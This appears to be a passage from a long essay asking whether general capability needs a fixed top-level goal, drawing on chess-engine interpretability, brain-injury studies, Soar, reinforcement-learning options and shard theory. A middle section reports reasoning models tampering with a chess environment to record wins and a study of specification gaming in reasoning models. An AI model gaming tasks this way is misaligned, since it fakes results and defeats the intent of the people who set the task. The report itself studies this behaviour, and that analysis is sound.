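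The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. When Stockfish could see a forced checkmate, the training data recorded a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the checkmate would take. The network therefore rated a win in three moves and a win in five about equally. It also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them, and occasionally it drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues remedied this with more chess knowledge, by letting Stockfish choose when several moves were all close to certain wins. That remedy counts against the conclusion a defender of the wrapper might draw from the failure, that a capability needs something above it to keep it on course.

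A network that plays without an external search might still do some searching internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle they studied three moves: Leela's own, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move. They found three kinds of evidence that Leela takes the third move into account when it chooses the first:

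- Leela stores information separately for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the information for one square with information from a slightly altered position. When they did this for the square where the third move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell sharply, typically enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Most other squares mattered much less.
- One component of the network carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, did serious damage to Leela's choice in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
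- A simple program that read Leela's internal activity could predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same method reached 15%.

Jenner and colleagues studied only difficult positions and one line of play in each, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that it does. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one good line, Leela often switched to another. He also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though they were weak at that distance and varied a lot between types of position.

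Look-ahead doesn't always determine what Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would choose at each stage of its internal processing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate stage but the final output was a different move. Most of these puzzles called for a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced it with a quieter move. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but later stages of the network overrode it in favour of cautious play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

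Leela's policy network complicates the idea of a routine that optimises for winning. It contains something like a search, but also habits that usually help it win and sometimes stop it from winning. Training produced both, and no higher goal is involved when they conflict. This mix also makes the network harder to retarget than minimax, where the goal is a set of scores that a programmer can change. In Leela's network, the preference for winning is spread through the look-ahead and the habits, and nobody has found a single place to change it.

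### What a top-level goal can still settle

A top-level goal can determine what the results of chess moves are worth, but not which moves lead to which results. Suppose a player in the last round of a tournament can choose between a move that leads to a certain draw and a gamble that wins 40% of the time and loses otherwise. With the usual scoring, the draw is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.4 on average, so the player should take the draw. If only first place carries a prize and only a win would secure it, the draw is worth nothing and the player should gamble. The wider goal changes the choice of move by changing the scores, but the chess routine still has to find the gamble and estimate its chances.

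The paperclip maximiser also has decisions to make outside the game. Suppose it can enter a tournament with a $100 prize. It has a 60% chance of winning at one second per move and a 70% chance at one minute per move, but the longer games use an extra $3 of electricity. The extra thinking gains it $10 on average, which is worth the $3. With a $20 prize the gain would be only $2, so it should play quickly. If the $100 tournament had an $80 entry fee, it should not enter. If its opponent owned a wire factory and was known to give generous discounts after winning, it might do best to lose on purpose. The chess routine can't be used to make these decisions, because its scale runs from a loss to a win and doesn't include money or wire.

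The chess example therefore shows only that the wrapper doesn't supply the skill, which people who think a wrapper is necessary can accept. In their view, the wrapper decides whether to play, what to play for, how much effort to spend, and even whether to acquire the skill.

However, these decisions only require a selector, which can be something other than a fixed top-level goal. With existing engines, people make most of them. Tomašev and colleagues had AlphaZero play some games at one second per move and others at one minute, to see how thinking time affected the results. Engines do make some smaller decisions about effort themselves. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, one version of Stockfish had to spend equal time on every legal move and was rated 2711. Another version, which had about the same total time but could divide it freely, was rated 2935. Dividing a fixed amount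 of time well takes knowledge of chess. To decide how much time a game deserves, though, the selector has to know what else the time could be used for.

### The same subgoal with more options

A chess engine like Stockfish or Leela is harmless partly because it can't consider anything outside the game. Before Leela's policy network chooses a move, the software sets the score of every illegal move to negative infinity, so however hard the engine optimises for winning, it can only output a legal move. Its inputs describe the pieces and a few facts about the game, such as castling rights. It has no representation of the computer it runs on or the person it is playing, and no way to act on either.

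A more general system can respond to the same instruction differently. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, told several reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in text before they answer) to beat a chess engine. Some of them interfered with the game environment instead of relying on their moves.

Language models had a good reason to look for alternatives to legal play, since they are poor chess players compared with engines. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, the 2026 study with the engine ratings, reports that no known language model has reached competition level by reasoning in words. Suppose a language model has a 1% chance of beating the engine with legal moves and a 90% chance of getting the software to record a win by tampering with the game. A process that picks whatever is most likely to produce a recorded win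 will tamper. The chess engine would never do this, but only because tampering isn't among its options.

A wrapper-mind isn't needed to explain the example. Winning the game was an ordinary subgoal that came from the experimenters. A system with that subgoal needs no further goal to find tampering useful, as long as it understands how the game software works and can act on it. So we can infer little from the chess engine's good behaviour about how a general reasoner will pursue the same subgoal, whether or not it has a fixed top-level goal. The tampering also isn't evidence that these models lack a wrapper.

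It is also unclear whether the models were searching for the most effective way to win. They may have picked up a habit of exploiting flaws in tasks because training rewarded it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models from all the leading AI companies sometimes meet the literal terms of a task in a way its designers did not intend. Reinforcement learning aimed at improving reasoning made this substantially more common. So did giving models more reasoning effort, as one would expect if they discover exploits by thinking about the task. But the researchers had no access to the companies' training environments, so they could not tell how much of the behaviour came from specific exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning that training had produced.

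An instruction to win "by legal moves only" would prohibit tampering, but it would work only if the model followed it, and only against the kinds of cheating that its wording covers. By contrast, the block on illegal moves in Leela's software works regardless of what the network has learned.

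## What does the human case show?

A chess engine has one narrow skill, and people make most of the decisions about when and why to use it. Human beings have broad skills and make most of those decisions for themselves, so they are a better test of whether general capabilities need a fixed top-level goal. Nostalgebraist's argument from the human case has three steps:

1. Humans became far more capable than other apes, across many kinds of problem.
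2. Human goals change, and people often permit or even welcome this. A goal-directed wrapper would try to prevent it, so humans do not have wrappers.
3. Therefore a mind can gain great general capability without a wrapper.

Both sides accept the first step, since people who expect AGIs to have wrappers often cite the rise of humans as a precedent for rapid gains in AI. The conclusion is only that a wrapper isn't necessary, which leaves open how many capable minds would have one. Nostalgebraist also goes further, saying he sees no reason to credit human abilities to our being more like wrapper-minds than other apes are. That is harder to establish because it depends on what changed in the brain.

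Benito, the office worker in johnswentworth's example, illustrates the first step, because he used the same general abilities for many unrelated tasks. He may have taken on these tasks to serve a further goal, such as keeping his job, but that goal contained no information about how to house 13 people at two days' notice.

To get through the whole list, Benito also had to decide what to do first, when to leave one job for another, and when to come back to it, which no single item required. Johnswentworth's account of search covers how someone plans each job, but not how they divide their day among the jobs. Brain injuries can damage the ability to divide time among jobs much more than the ability to plan each one.

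### Do human goals really change?

The second step requires a change in a person's top-level goals. Someone who runs marathons only for their health and stops after a knee injury has given up only an instrumental goal.

People report that their values change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Young, middle-aged and older people all said they had changed a lot in the past decade and expected to change relatively little in the next. But people may misremember what they cared about ten years ago, and the survey doesn't separate what they valued for its own sake from what they valued as a means to something else.

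Some apparent changes in a person's values can be explained as changes in their beliefs. quetzal_rainbow, commenting on nostalgebraist's follow-up post, argued that many human values amount to "what others do" or "what my moral authority tells me to do". If so, a person who moves abroad and starts to care about punctuality still has the old goal of fitting in, and has learned something about their new neighbours. This explanation is plausible for manners and fashions, but less so for someone who turns against the values of everyone around them and loses their friends as a result.

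Nostalgebraist gives the example of a parent who claims to love their child unconditionally but has never considered a machine that could turn the child's mind into Napoleon's. Once they consider it, they may find that their love has a condition. He concludes that our values have to be open to revision, as our beliefs are, because we can only care about things as we understand them. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, agrees with his main argument but replies that the parent's value need not have changed. The value may always have been active only in certain contexts, and the parent may now be describing it more accurately. Turner does think people change what influences their decisions all the time, for instance when they get over a phobia.

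The best evidence against a wrapper is that people accept changes to their own goals. A student may take an ethics course knowing that it could change what she cares about, and a couple may decide to have a child while expecting to want different things afterwards. People do protect some goals. Few parents, for example, would take a pill that made them stop loving their children. But people leave other goals open to change, which is enough for nostalgebraist's second step unless all of these goals serve some deeper goal that never changes.

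### Patients who can solve problems but not run errands

Some brain injuries come close to separating problem-solving from self-direction, but the forum debate about wrappers makes little use of this evidence. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) studied three people with injuries to the front of the brain. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, a review by Chau, Law and colleagues (2025), reports that each scored above 112 on both the verbal and performance scales of a standard IQ test, where the average is 100.

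Shallice and Burgess then gave the three patients two less structured tests. In one, they had 15 minutes to divide among six simple tasks and could switch whenever they liked, subject to a few rules about order and timing. In the other, they had to run a list of errands in a real shopping street. All three had severe difficulty, typically because they spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not reactivate it later without a cue from their surroundings.

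Chau and colleagues describe other patients like this. After damage to the front of his brain, an architect still scored average or better on a wide range of tests, but he could no longer produce designs and had to retire. In a simulated interior design task, he used his professional knowledge to structure the problem but got no further. In another study, 18 patients with damage to the frontal pole, the foremost part of the brain, did about as well as healthy people on a standard planning puzzle, but did poorly when asked to plan a trip for an imaginary couple within limits on cost and time.

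An IQ test requires little of this kind of organisation because the examiner does most of the selector's work, deciding which question comes next and when to start and stop. On a shopping street, the patient has to make those decisions.

Some patients also fail to act on a goal that they can state. In *The central executive component of working memory*, a project report, Duncan recounts an earlier case in which a patient was given scissors and string and told not to cut the string yet. He began cutting at once. When the examiner pointed this out, he kept cutting while saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

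In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) use the term "goal neglect" for cases where a person disregards a requirement they understand and remember. Goal neglect also occurs in people with no brain injury, especially when a task is new, gives little feedback and has several requirements at once.

In one test described in the earlier project report, pairs of letters or numbers flashed up side by side, one pair every 0.4 seconds. Participants had to read aloud the letters on one side and ignore all the numbers. After the tenth pair, a plus sign meant they should watch the right side from then on, and a minus sign meant the left. Of 90 healthy adults, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first block of 12 trials, yet all 15 could repeat the rule correctly at the end. After further reminders, seven of them began to follow it. Of seven patients with damage mainly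 to the frontal lobes, five failed the first block.

In Duncan's account, some candidate goals come from a person's surroundings and others from the goals they are already pursuing. The brain weighs these candidates by importance, and the person pursues the most important one. Someone who goes into the kitchen to make breakfast and finds that the cat has released a bird there can drop breakfast and deal with the bird. This selection process does not need one permanent goal. Goal neglect occurs when a goal the person knows about receives too little weight to control what they do.

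### Patients who wait for a prompt

Some brain injuries impair initiative. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane introduced the concept of "loss of psychic self-activation", which he and Bruno Dubois also called auto-activation deficit. It often follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* reports that patients rarely move or speak spontaneously, show almost no initiative and describe their minds as empty. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* reports that they may stay quietly in one place all day. But other people can partly and temporarily reverse the condition by giving patients something to respond to.

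A patient who does little until prompted may still have abilities that they no longer start using on their own. Similarly, the route planner A* does nothing between requests, but that is not evidence that it is bad at finding routes.

Patients can fail to act even when they have a goal. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes a related condition called adynamia, in which people often talk about their plans and know what they want to do but can't get started. They may have the ability needed to achieve their goal, but having the goal isn't enough to make them use it.

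### How clean is the separation?

These cases suggest that people who lose the ability to direct their problem-solving can still retain much of it, but can no longer act effectively on their own. Some problem-solving abilities survive much better than others.

Duncan's project report includes three more patients of the kind that Shallice and Burgess studied. Their scores on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which averages many subtests, were 126, 130 and 128. On the Culture Fair test, which consists of unfamiliar puzzles about shapes, the same patients scored 87, 109 and 99. The average gap was 30 points. So we can't conclude from a high Wechsler score that an injury has spared someone's ability to reason about new problems, which is the general-purpose ability that matters most for the argument about AGI.

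Later studies suggest that the patients' failure at errands is not just a result of worse reasoning. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises earlier work on several groups of patients with frontal damage or disease. When researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, the ability that tests like Culture Fair measure, the patients did as well as healthy people at sorting cards and listing words, but still did worse on tests that required them to juggle several tasks.

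Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, found a similar gap in 32 patients with damage to various parts of the brain. In one test, people had nine minutes to work on three sorting jobs for a hotel and were told to divide the time equally. They had to turn a clock around to check the time. The patients had substantial difficulties on this test and two others compared with 30 people without brain damage, and lower fluid intelligence did not explain these difficulties.

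But Smith and colleagues also found that doing badly on one of the three tests did not strongly predict doing badly on the others, and that the difficulties followed damage in many places. They suggest that there may be no specific process for controlling complex behaviour, and that complex tasks are sensitive to damage because they have many parts that can go wrong. If so, the patients have not lost a separate selector, and many processes may contribute to selection, including some that also solve problems.

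The evidence from auto-activation deficit has a similar weakness. Some patients lose their initiative without any measurable loss of thinking ability, but many have both problems. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a stroke patient who lost initiative, had trouble with planning and control, and produced false memories. Answering a question or starting a simple activity when prompted also doesn't show that a patient could carry out a long project by responding to prompts.

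The patient studies bear mainly on Selector, one of the four claims that "a capability needs a goal" can stand for. Broad abilities are of limited use to someone who can't choose among tasks, return to unfinished ones or get started. An AI working unsupervised would need to do these things too. But the studies give no reason to think that the choices must serve a single goal, or that such a goal must never change. The patients did badly because they couldn't manage several temporary goals at once, and the experimenters had given them those goals only a few minutes earlier.

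Research on the frontal pole may offer a reply to nostalgebraist's stronger claim about apes. According to Chau and colleagues, the human frontal pole has expanded greatly compared with that of other primates, and its outer part has no clear match in macaque monkeys. This part becomes active when people pass up the option that has been most rewarding so far to explore another. It also tracks the value of options they didn't choose. When researchers disrupted it with magnetic pulses, people explored less strategically, but their random exploration did not change. So some of humans' advantage may come from a better selector as well as from better tools. But a better selector isn't a wrapper, and the comparison with macaques may be weak evidence about apes, because chimpanzees have a pattern of folds in this region similar to that of humans.

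### Are humans wrapper-minds some of the time?

Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI alignment, agrees that humans are not wrapper-minds but thinks they have the general problem-solving procedure that a wrapper-mind would use, and that they work towards one target each time they use it. When someone decides to make coffee, they plan the important parts and leave the individual movements to habit. While they carry out the plan, Ruthenis argues, their reasoning is essentially the same as a wrapper-mind's.

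Ruthenis also thinks people can keep this up over longer periods if they have enough willpower. A person determined to earn a first million dollars, or to prevent human extinction, may arrange years of their life around that goal. Most people don't. Ruthenis thinks consistent effort brings in resources that a person could use for whatever they value, but that people also value the freedom to change and regard it as part of being human.

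Target is the claim that a single run of planning has a single target. Someone working out the cheapest train to Rome does not stop to reconsider whether they want a holiday, but they might reconsider the next day, and having a plan does not prevent that. A wrapper would also have to control what happens between runs. Someone who makes a million dollars and then takes up painting did not use the first goal to decide what to do next. An illness in the family could also end the project before they succeed.

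Shallice and Burgess's patients carried on with one task for too long and neglected the rest. Human competence therefore depends partly on the ability to stop a task before finishing it. Ruthenis could fairly answer that a wrapper with a broad goal would also interrupt its tasks, since it would have reasons to do all of them. So the patients are not evidence against wrappers as such, but they do show that a person's concentration on one task isn't a small-scale version of a wrapper, because a wrapper would also have to decide when to stop the task.

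Ruthenis's account suggests that a human and a wrapper-mind could differ little in engineering terms. If the same planner can serve any goal, a selector that always returns the same goal would be enough to turn a flexible mind into a wrapper-mind. The human case shows that capability doesn't require this change, but it doesn't show that the change would be difficult to make.

### A goal nobody has worked out

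The standard position, as Vladimir Nesov put it to nostalgebraist, is that human values are one very detailed goal. On this view, people's shifting and conflicting wishes are evidence about the goal they would arrive at if they fully extrapolated their values. A young man who wants fame and later wants a quiet family life may have been wrong about his real goal at first, or his real goal may include fame in youth and family life later. Either way, his change of mind would not be evidence against a fixed goal.

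Nesov doesn't hold this position himself. Later in the same discussion he said that human values, as people express them, are not like a wrapper-mind's goal. But he thinks it would be a good idea for humans, or AGIs similar to them, to eventually build wrapper-minds to manage the universe.

Nostalgebraist's argument is about what it took to produce human capabilities. The standard position may still be right about what people ought to want, or would want after ideal reflection. But people learned to farm, navigate and prove theorems even though nobody has yet worked out the final human goal, and a goal that would emerge from future reflection isn't controlling anyone's behaviour now.

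Defenders of the position can avoid this objection by saying that the complex goal already exists in the brain and controls behaviour without our knowledge. That would be a real wrapper, but they would have to say in advance which changes of mind it rules out. Otherwise their claim is no stronger than the claim that every system maximises some utility function.

### Innate drives as a fixed controller

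Hunger, pain, fear and sexual desire appear early in life, or mature on a biological schedule, and no one can argue another person out of them. In the same discussion, a commenter, Alex Beyman, asked whether evolution consistently produces minds that optimise for survival and reproduction. He granted that people can overcome the fear of death long enough to kill themselves, but said the instinct is strong enough that life has lasted three billion years.

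This confuses what our ancestors were selected for with what they were trying to do. Natural selection favoured creatures that left more descendants, but it gave them many separate desires that tended to lead to reproduction. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who also commented on the post, expects that training an AI for a single goal in a complex environment would similarly produce a system that pursues a range of shallow proxies for that goal. In humans, the proxies stop leading to reproduction when circumstances change. For example, people who use contraception satisfy a desire that evolved because it led to children, while avoiding pregnancy.

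A better version of the objection treats the drives themselves, rather than reproduction, as the fixed controller. The drives may well be permanent, but they conflict, and people overrule each of them at times. Hunger strikers refuse food, and firefighters walk into burning buildings. The drives would amount to a single fixed goal only if something weighed them on one unchanging scale.

The brain may have some way of making such comparisons. Chau and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between options during brain scans. Activity in one region near the front of the brain reflected an option's value when each option was a single gamble, and activity in the outer frontal pole did so when each option combined 20 gambles. This suggests that the brain evaluates options at the moment of choice, but it doesn't show that the brain values them on the same scale from one year to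 the next, which a wrapper would require.

The innate part could also be a fixed system in the brain that strengthens whatever behaviour led to food, comfort or approval, while the goals that people learn this way keep changing. That system would be a fixed rule for changing goals, which isn't the same as a fixed goal. People can also decline to seek the reward once they understand it. Someone who believes that heroin would be intensely rewarding, and would make them want more of it, has a good reason to avoid it. If reward were their top-level goal, they would count the intense reward as a reason to take it.

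Human drives limit how much the human case can reassure us about AI. They may keep people's changing goals within a fairly narrow range, so that most of us still care about food, safety and other people, whatever else we pursue. An AI without a fixed top-level goal would not automatically have anything similar to limit its goals.

### One species with limited power

A single example can refute the claim that general capability always needs a goal-directed wrapper, but it is poor evidence about what capable minds are usually like. All humans share one evolutionary history and one basic brain design, so they are not independent examples.

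Human power is also limited, and flexible goals may depend on those limits. People can't rewrite their own brains to fix a goal in place, and they can't foresee most of what will change their minds. A commenter called Lumpyproletariat argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind could predict every experience and argument that would alter its goals, work out what values it would end up with, and act on them immediately. Nobody could then persuade it of anything, because it would already have considered every argument they might make.

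That argument makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the changes have only one possible endpoint. If the order of a mind's experiences affects what it comes to value, it may foresee several possible final values and have no basis for choosing among them. The second is that foreseeing a future desire gives a mind a reason to act on it now. An eight-year-old can predict that she will want to date at sixteen without wanting to date now. A more powerful mind might well have more stable goals than a human does, but it would need a motive as well as intelligence to turn foresight into stability.

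Humans might also have become more capable with a wrapper. A person who never lost interest in their projects would finish more of them, and wouldn't spend a decade training for a career they later abandon. The human case can't settle this, because there are no humans with wrappers to compare. It shows what human minds have managed without a fixed top-level goal, up to a human level of ability. Anyone who thinks a wrapper becomes necessary above that level needs a separate argument.

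## Without a fixed top-level goal, what chooses subgoals and keeps them from clashing?

Imagine a household robot that has to cook soup, wash clothes and keep its battery charged. It may have an excellent planner, but a planner does nothing until it receives a goal. A goal-directed wrapper would do three jobs for the robot:

- *Starting*: deciding that now is the time to cook.
- *Stopping*: ending the cooking when the soup is ready, when it is clearly not going to work, or when something else has become more urgent.
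- *Protecting*: making sure that the cooking doesn't ruin another task, for instance by draining the battery while wet clothes are still in the machine.

A robot without a goal-directed wrapper needs another way to choose subgoals and keep them from clashing, and a mechanism that is good at one of these jobs may be useless for the other.

A system that only reasons also needs something to choose its subgoals. From the fact that a bridge is four metres high, it can validly infer that the bridge is four metres high or painted green, and infinitely many other things. Logic determines which conclusions follow, but not which are worth drawing. That depends on the purpose, since a lorry driver needs to know the bridge's height and a historian needs to know its age. The purpose also determines when to stop. A driver with a three-metre lorry can stop measuring once she is sure the bridge is higher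 than that. One inquiry can also ruin another, as when a chemist uses up the whole sample on the first test.

### A person who supplies each task

In the simplest case, a person chooses the subgoals by making requests. The system finishes each request and then waits for the next one. People use route planners and chess engines this way.

This handles starting, but a request like "stir the soup" often leaves out when to stop. *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, a 1995 paper about a program that takes instructions from people, lists knowing when to end an action separately from knowing how to choose it and how to perform it. Protecting is harder still, because the person has to foresee the clashes. If they ask for soup and forget about the wet clothes, the robot has no reason to save power for the washing machine.

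A robot that simply runs each request does not have a fixed top-level goal of doing whatever its user asks. A robot with that goal would have reasons to act between requests. It might try to stop the user from going away for the weekend, or encourage requests that are easy to fulfil. The robot that simply runs each request has no such reasons. Its drawback is that it depends on other people for initiative, like the brain-injured patients who act only when prompted. A long task also involves thousands of small decisions, and nobody wants to make all of them for a robot.

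### Subgoals that come from getting stuck

A system can create many of its subgoals itself if it treats every gap in its knowledge as a problem to solve. GPS did a simple version of this when it set itself the goal of making an operation applicable. Allen Newell, who had worked on GPS, later helped to develop a much more general version called Soar, which Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986), in *Soar*, presented as an architecture for general intelligence. Researchers still use it, and Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes how it makes a decision:

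1. Some rules propose operators, which are actions the agent could take, either in the world or in its own reasoning.
2. Other rules evaluate the proposals. They may prefer A to B, for example, or reject C.
3. A fixed procedure reads these preferences and selects an operator.
4. Further rules carry out the selected operator.

Soar reaches an impasse when no rule proposes an operator, when the preferences don't determine which operator to select, or when no rule can carry out the selected operator. It then creates a substate, a separate workspace with access to everything in the state above it. According to Soar's manual, the goal in the substate is to resolve the impasse.

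Suppose a robot heading for another room could leave by either of two doors and has no rule for choosing between them. In the substate, it can simulate going through each door and check which one brings it closer to its destination. This produces a preference for one door, which breaks the tie, and the substate disappears. Soar can then turn the reasoning into a new rule so that the same tie won't stop the robot again.

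Soar starts a subgoal when it lacks the knowledge to make a decision. This also gives its inference a purpose, which is to find that knowledge. Soar works on the subgoal in a substate, which ends automatically as soon as a decision becomes possible in the state above, whether or not the reasoning in the substate contributed. In Laird's example, an agent is deliberating over which of several blocks to move when a person removes all but one of them. Only one proposal remains, so Soar selects it and abandons the deliberation.

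In Soar, reasoning in a substate can't disrupt the processing above it, and commands to the robot's motors have to go through the top state, where other reasoning can monitor them. These safeguards don't protect the battery or the wet clothes. For those, the robot needs rules like the one in Laird's tower-building example, which rejects any move of a block already in the tower. A programmer has to write such rules, or the agent has to learn them.

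Soar's architecture has no top-level goal, although every subgoal serves the decision above it. An agent's current goals are ordinary entries in its working memory, and in the manual's example the goal of building a tower comes with the task. Even the reward that Soar uses for learning comes from rules, such as one that gives a positive reward when the robot picks up the right object. The only permanent part is the procedure that reads the preferences, which would work as well for demolishing a tower as for building one. But getting stuck is not enough to give an idle agent something worth doing. If no rule proposes anything in the top state, Soar will create a substate to look for a proposal, and it can judge what it finds only by goals it already has.

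### Options and a common reward

An agent can also learn when to start and stop its subgoals. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced a widely used way to do this in reinforcement learning. They defined an option as a course of action with three parts:

- I, the set of states in which the option can start,
- π, the policy that chooses actions while the option runs,
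- β(s), the probability that the option stops when it reaches state s.

For an option called "open the door", the starting set I contains the states in which there is a door, π is the policy for reaching for the handle and turning it, and the stopping probability β is 1 once the door is open. A higher-level policy picks an option from those that can start in the current state, lets it run until it stops, and picks again. To choose well, the agent learns Q(s, o), the long-run reward it can expect from following option o from state s.

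An agent can sometimes do better by stopping an option early. At each step it can compare Q(s, o), the value of continuing, with V(s), the value of choosing again from the same state. Sutton and colleagues proved that dropping an option whenever V(s) is higher never lowers the agent's expected reward, and raises it if there is any chance that such a state will occur. In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open area using seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark. It takes 600 steps if it always goes all the way to each landmark, and 474 if it can switch early and cut corners. The shortest possible route takes 425.

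This is a good answer to the problem of stopping, but it works because Q and V measure the same reward. The agent's objective is to maximise expected future reward, so this framework does have a top-level goal after all. That goal need not be permanent, though. A system that takes its goal as an input, like the one Schaul and colleagues trained, could learn a different set of values for each reward function and switch between them on request. Comparing two options requires a single standard only for as long as the comparison lasts, which is less than the Fixity claim requires.

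The options framework also offers some protection against clashes. Sutton and colleagues trained an option for a subgoal by giving a value g to each state in which the option can end, and adding the ordinary reward the agent collects on the way. Suppose an open door is worth 10 points, and the agent loses 0.1 points for each second and 5 for a broken lock. Turning the handle takes four seconds and scores 9.6. Kicking the door in takes one second and scores 4.9, so the option learns to use the handle. But if the broken lock brings no penalty until a burglary a week later, kicking scores 9.9 and the option learns to kick. Penalties that arise after the option ends affect its training only if someone has included them in g. Sutton and colleagues took the subgoals as given and left open where they should come from.

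### Values that a situation activates

In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values, a person's situation does much to select their subgoals. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, a research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile triggering the brain's reward system. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. With enough repetition, the person forms a "shard", a value that influences their decisions in situations like those where it formed. Shards can also draw on other abilities. *Shard theory is it true for humans* recounts Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice and learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and then to work out where it might be.

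On this account, a subgoal starts when the situation activates a shard strongly enough, and stops when the situation changes or another shard becomes stronger. Engineers have built similar selectors. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how rules in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, compete when their conditions match the contents of certain memory slots. One of these slots holds the current goal. Because a winning rule can change a slot's contents, a low-level process can replace the goal, which a wrapper would never allow.

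Selection by context is weakest at protecting subgoals that are already under way. If someone has a cake in the oven when a friend invites them out, the cake is safe only if something reminds them of it. The smell of smoke would remind them too late. If they imagine the evening in some detail, they may picture the burnt cake and stay at home, so looking ahead gives some protection, but only for the things they happen to think of.

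None of this needs a fixed top-level goal, since the strength of each shard changes with experience, but a goal might still emerge from the shards. One commenter on *Shard theory is it true for humans* accepts the theory for very basic reinforcement learning systems but suggests that larger ones, running for longer, might develop higher-level goals. *Broad picture of human values* goes further and tries to reconcile shards with one utility function that stays the same across cultures and throughout people's lives, even as their behaviour and stated preferences change. That function would be a top-level goal in another form, though its defenders, like those of a hidden human goal, still have to say which behaviour it rules out.

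### Prices inside one mind

Prices are a more systematic way to protect subgoals from each other. In the discussion of *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a post about how subgoals constrain each other, one commenter imagined an AGI with too many robots to plan all their movements together. The AGI could set internal prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else it uses, look for ways to "make money" in each decision separately, and then adjust the prices.

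Suppose our household robot has six hours to divide between cooking and cleaning. Cooking for x hours is worth 12x − x² and cleaning for y hours is worth 8y − y², so each extra hour adds less than the one before. Each task is charged the same price per hour and is given hours until another would add less than the price. At a price of 2, cooking gets five hours and cleaning gets three, for a total of eight, two more than the robot has. At a price of 4, cooking gets four and cleaning gets two, which uses exactly six hours and gives the highest possible total value, 44. The cooking routine doesn't need information about cleaning, because the price already reflects what else the robot could do with its time.

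Another commenter supported this with standard results from economics, which link efficient allocations of scarce resources to prices, but only under certain conditions. One is that a resource's value to one buyer doesn't depend on who else has it. The commenter's example of a failure was a handbag that people want only while it is exclusive, so its price never settles. The results also need something like the diminishing returns in the cooking example. If cooking and cleaning each needed four hours to be worth anything, and were then worth 10 each, no price would make the total come to six hours. Below 2.5 an hour each task would get four hours, above 2.5 neither would get any, and at exactly 2.5 the total could be zero, four or eight. Setting a price at all can also be difficult. A third participant doubted that an AGI could put a sensible price on damage to its reputation among humans,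 who would respond to its actions in complex and chaotic ways.

Prices coordinate tasks, but they don't determine how much a clean floor is worth compared with a bowl of soup. The example assumed their relative worth when it added the two values. If cleaning counted double, the best division would be 3⅓ hours of cooking and 2⅔ of cleaning. When a permanent formula like this underlies the prices, the market is only a way of calculating the best division, and the formula is the top-level goal.

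The alternative is to give each task a budget. Each task's share of time then depends on its budget, and nobody needs to write a formula for total value. With diminishing returns, an observer could still find weights for the tasks that make the result look optimal for a single overall goal. But if budgets grow when tasks succeed and shrink when they fail, those weights will change from week to week, so there is no fixed goal.

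A budget still requires a common scale of value. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people don't have one, and can compare two things only on some particular value, such as comfort or cost, that depends on their goals and current state. They connect this with a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose someone is choosing between holidays A, B and C. They rank them A, B, C on cost, B, C, A on comfort, and C, A, B on scenery. If each ranking counts as one vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings that meets a few modest conditions can always produce a consistent ranking unless one voter always gets their way.

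A value that always overrode a person's other values would be a top-level goal, so a defender of the wrapper can fairly cite this theorem. However, the theorem concerns consistency, and someone whose preferences are occasionally circular may waste some time making choices but still be very capable.

### Cocoa and a restaurant

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, who also wrote about general-purpose search) and Lorell suggest that subgoals might be able to avoid interfering with each other without any top-level goal. Their example is a person whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done. But if they still need to buy cocoa, a melted oven would matter a great deal, and so would smashed eggs or spilled milk. The goal of getting cocoa comes with unstated constraints, because it is only worth achieving if the other ingredients and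 the oven survive.

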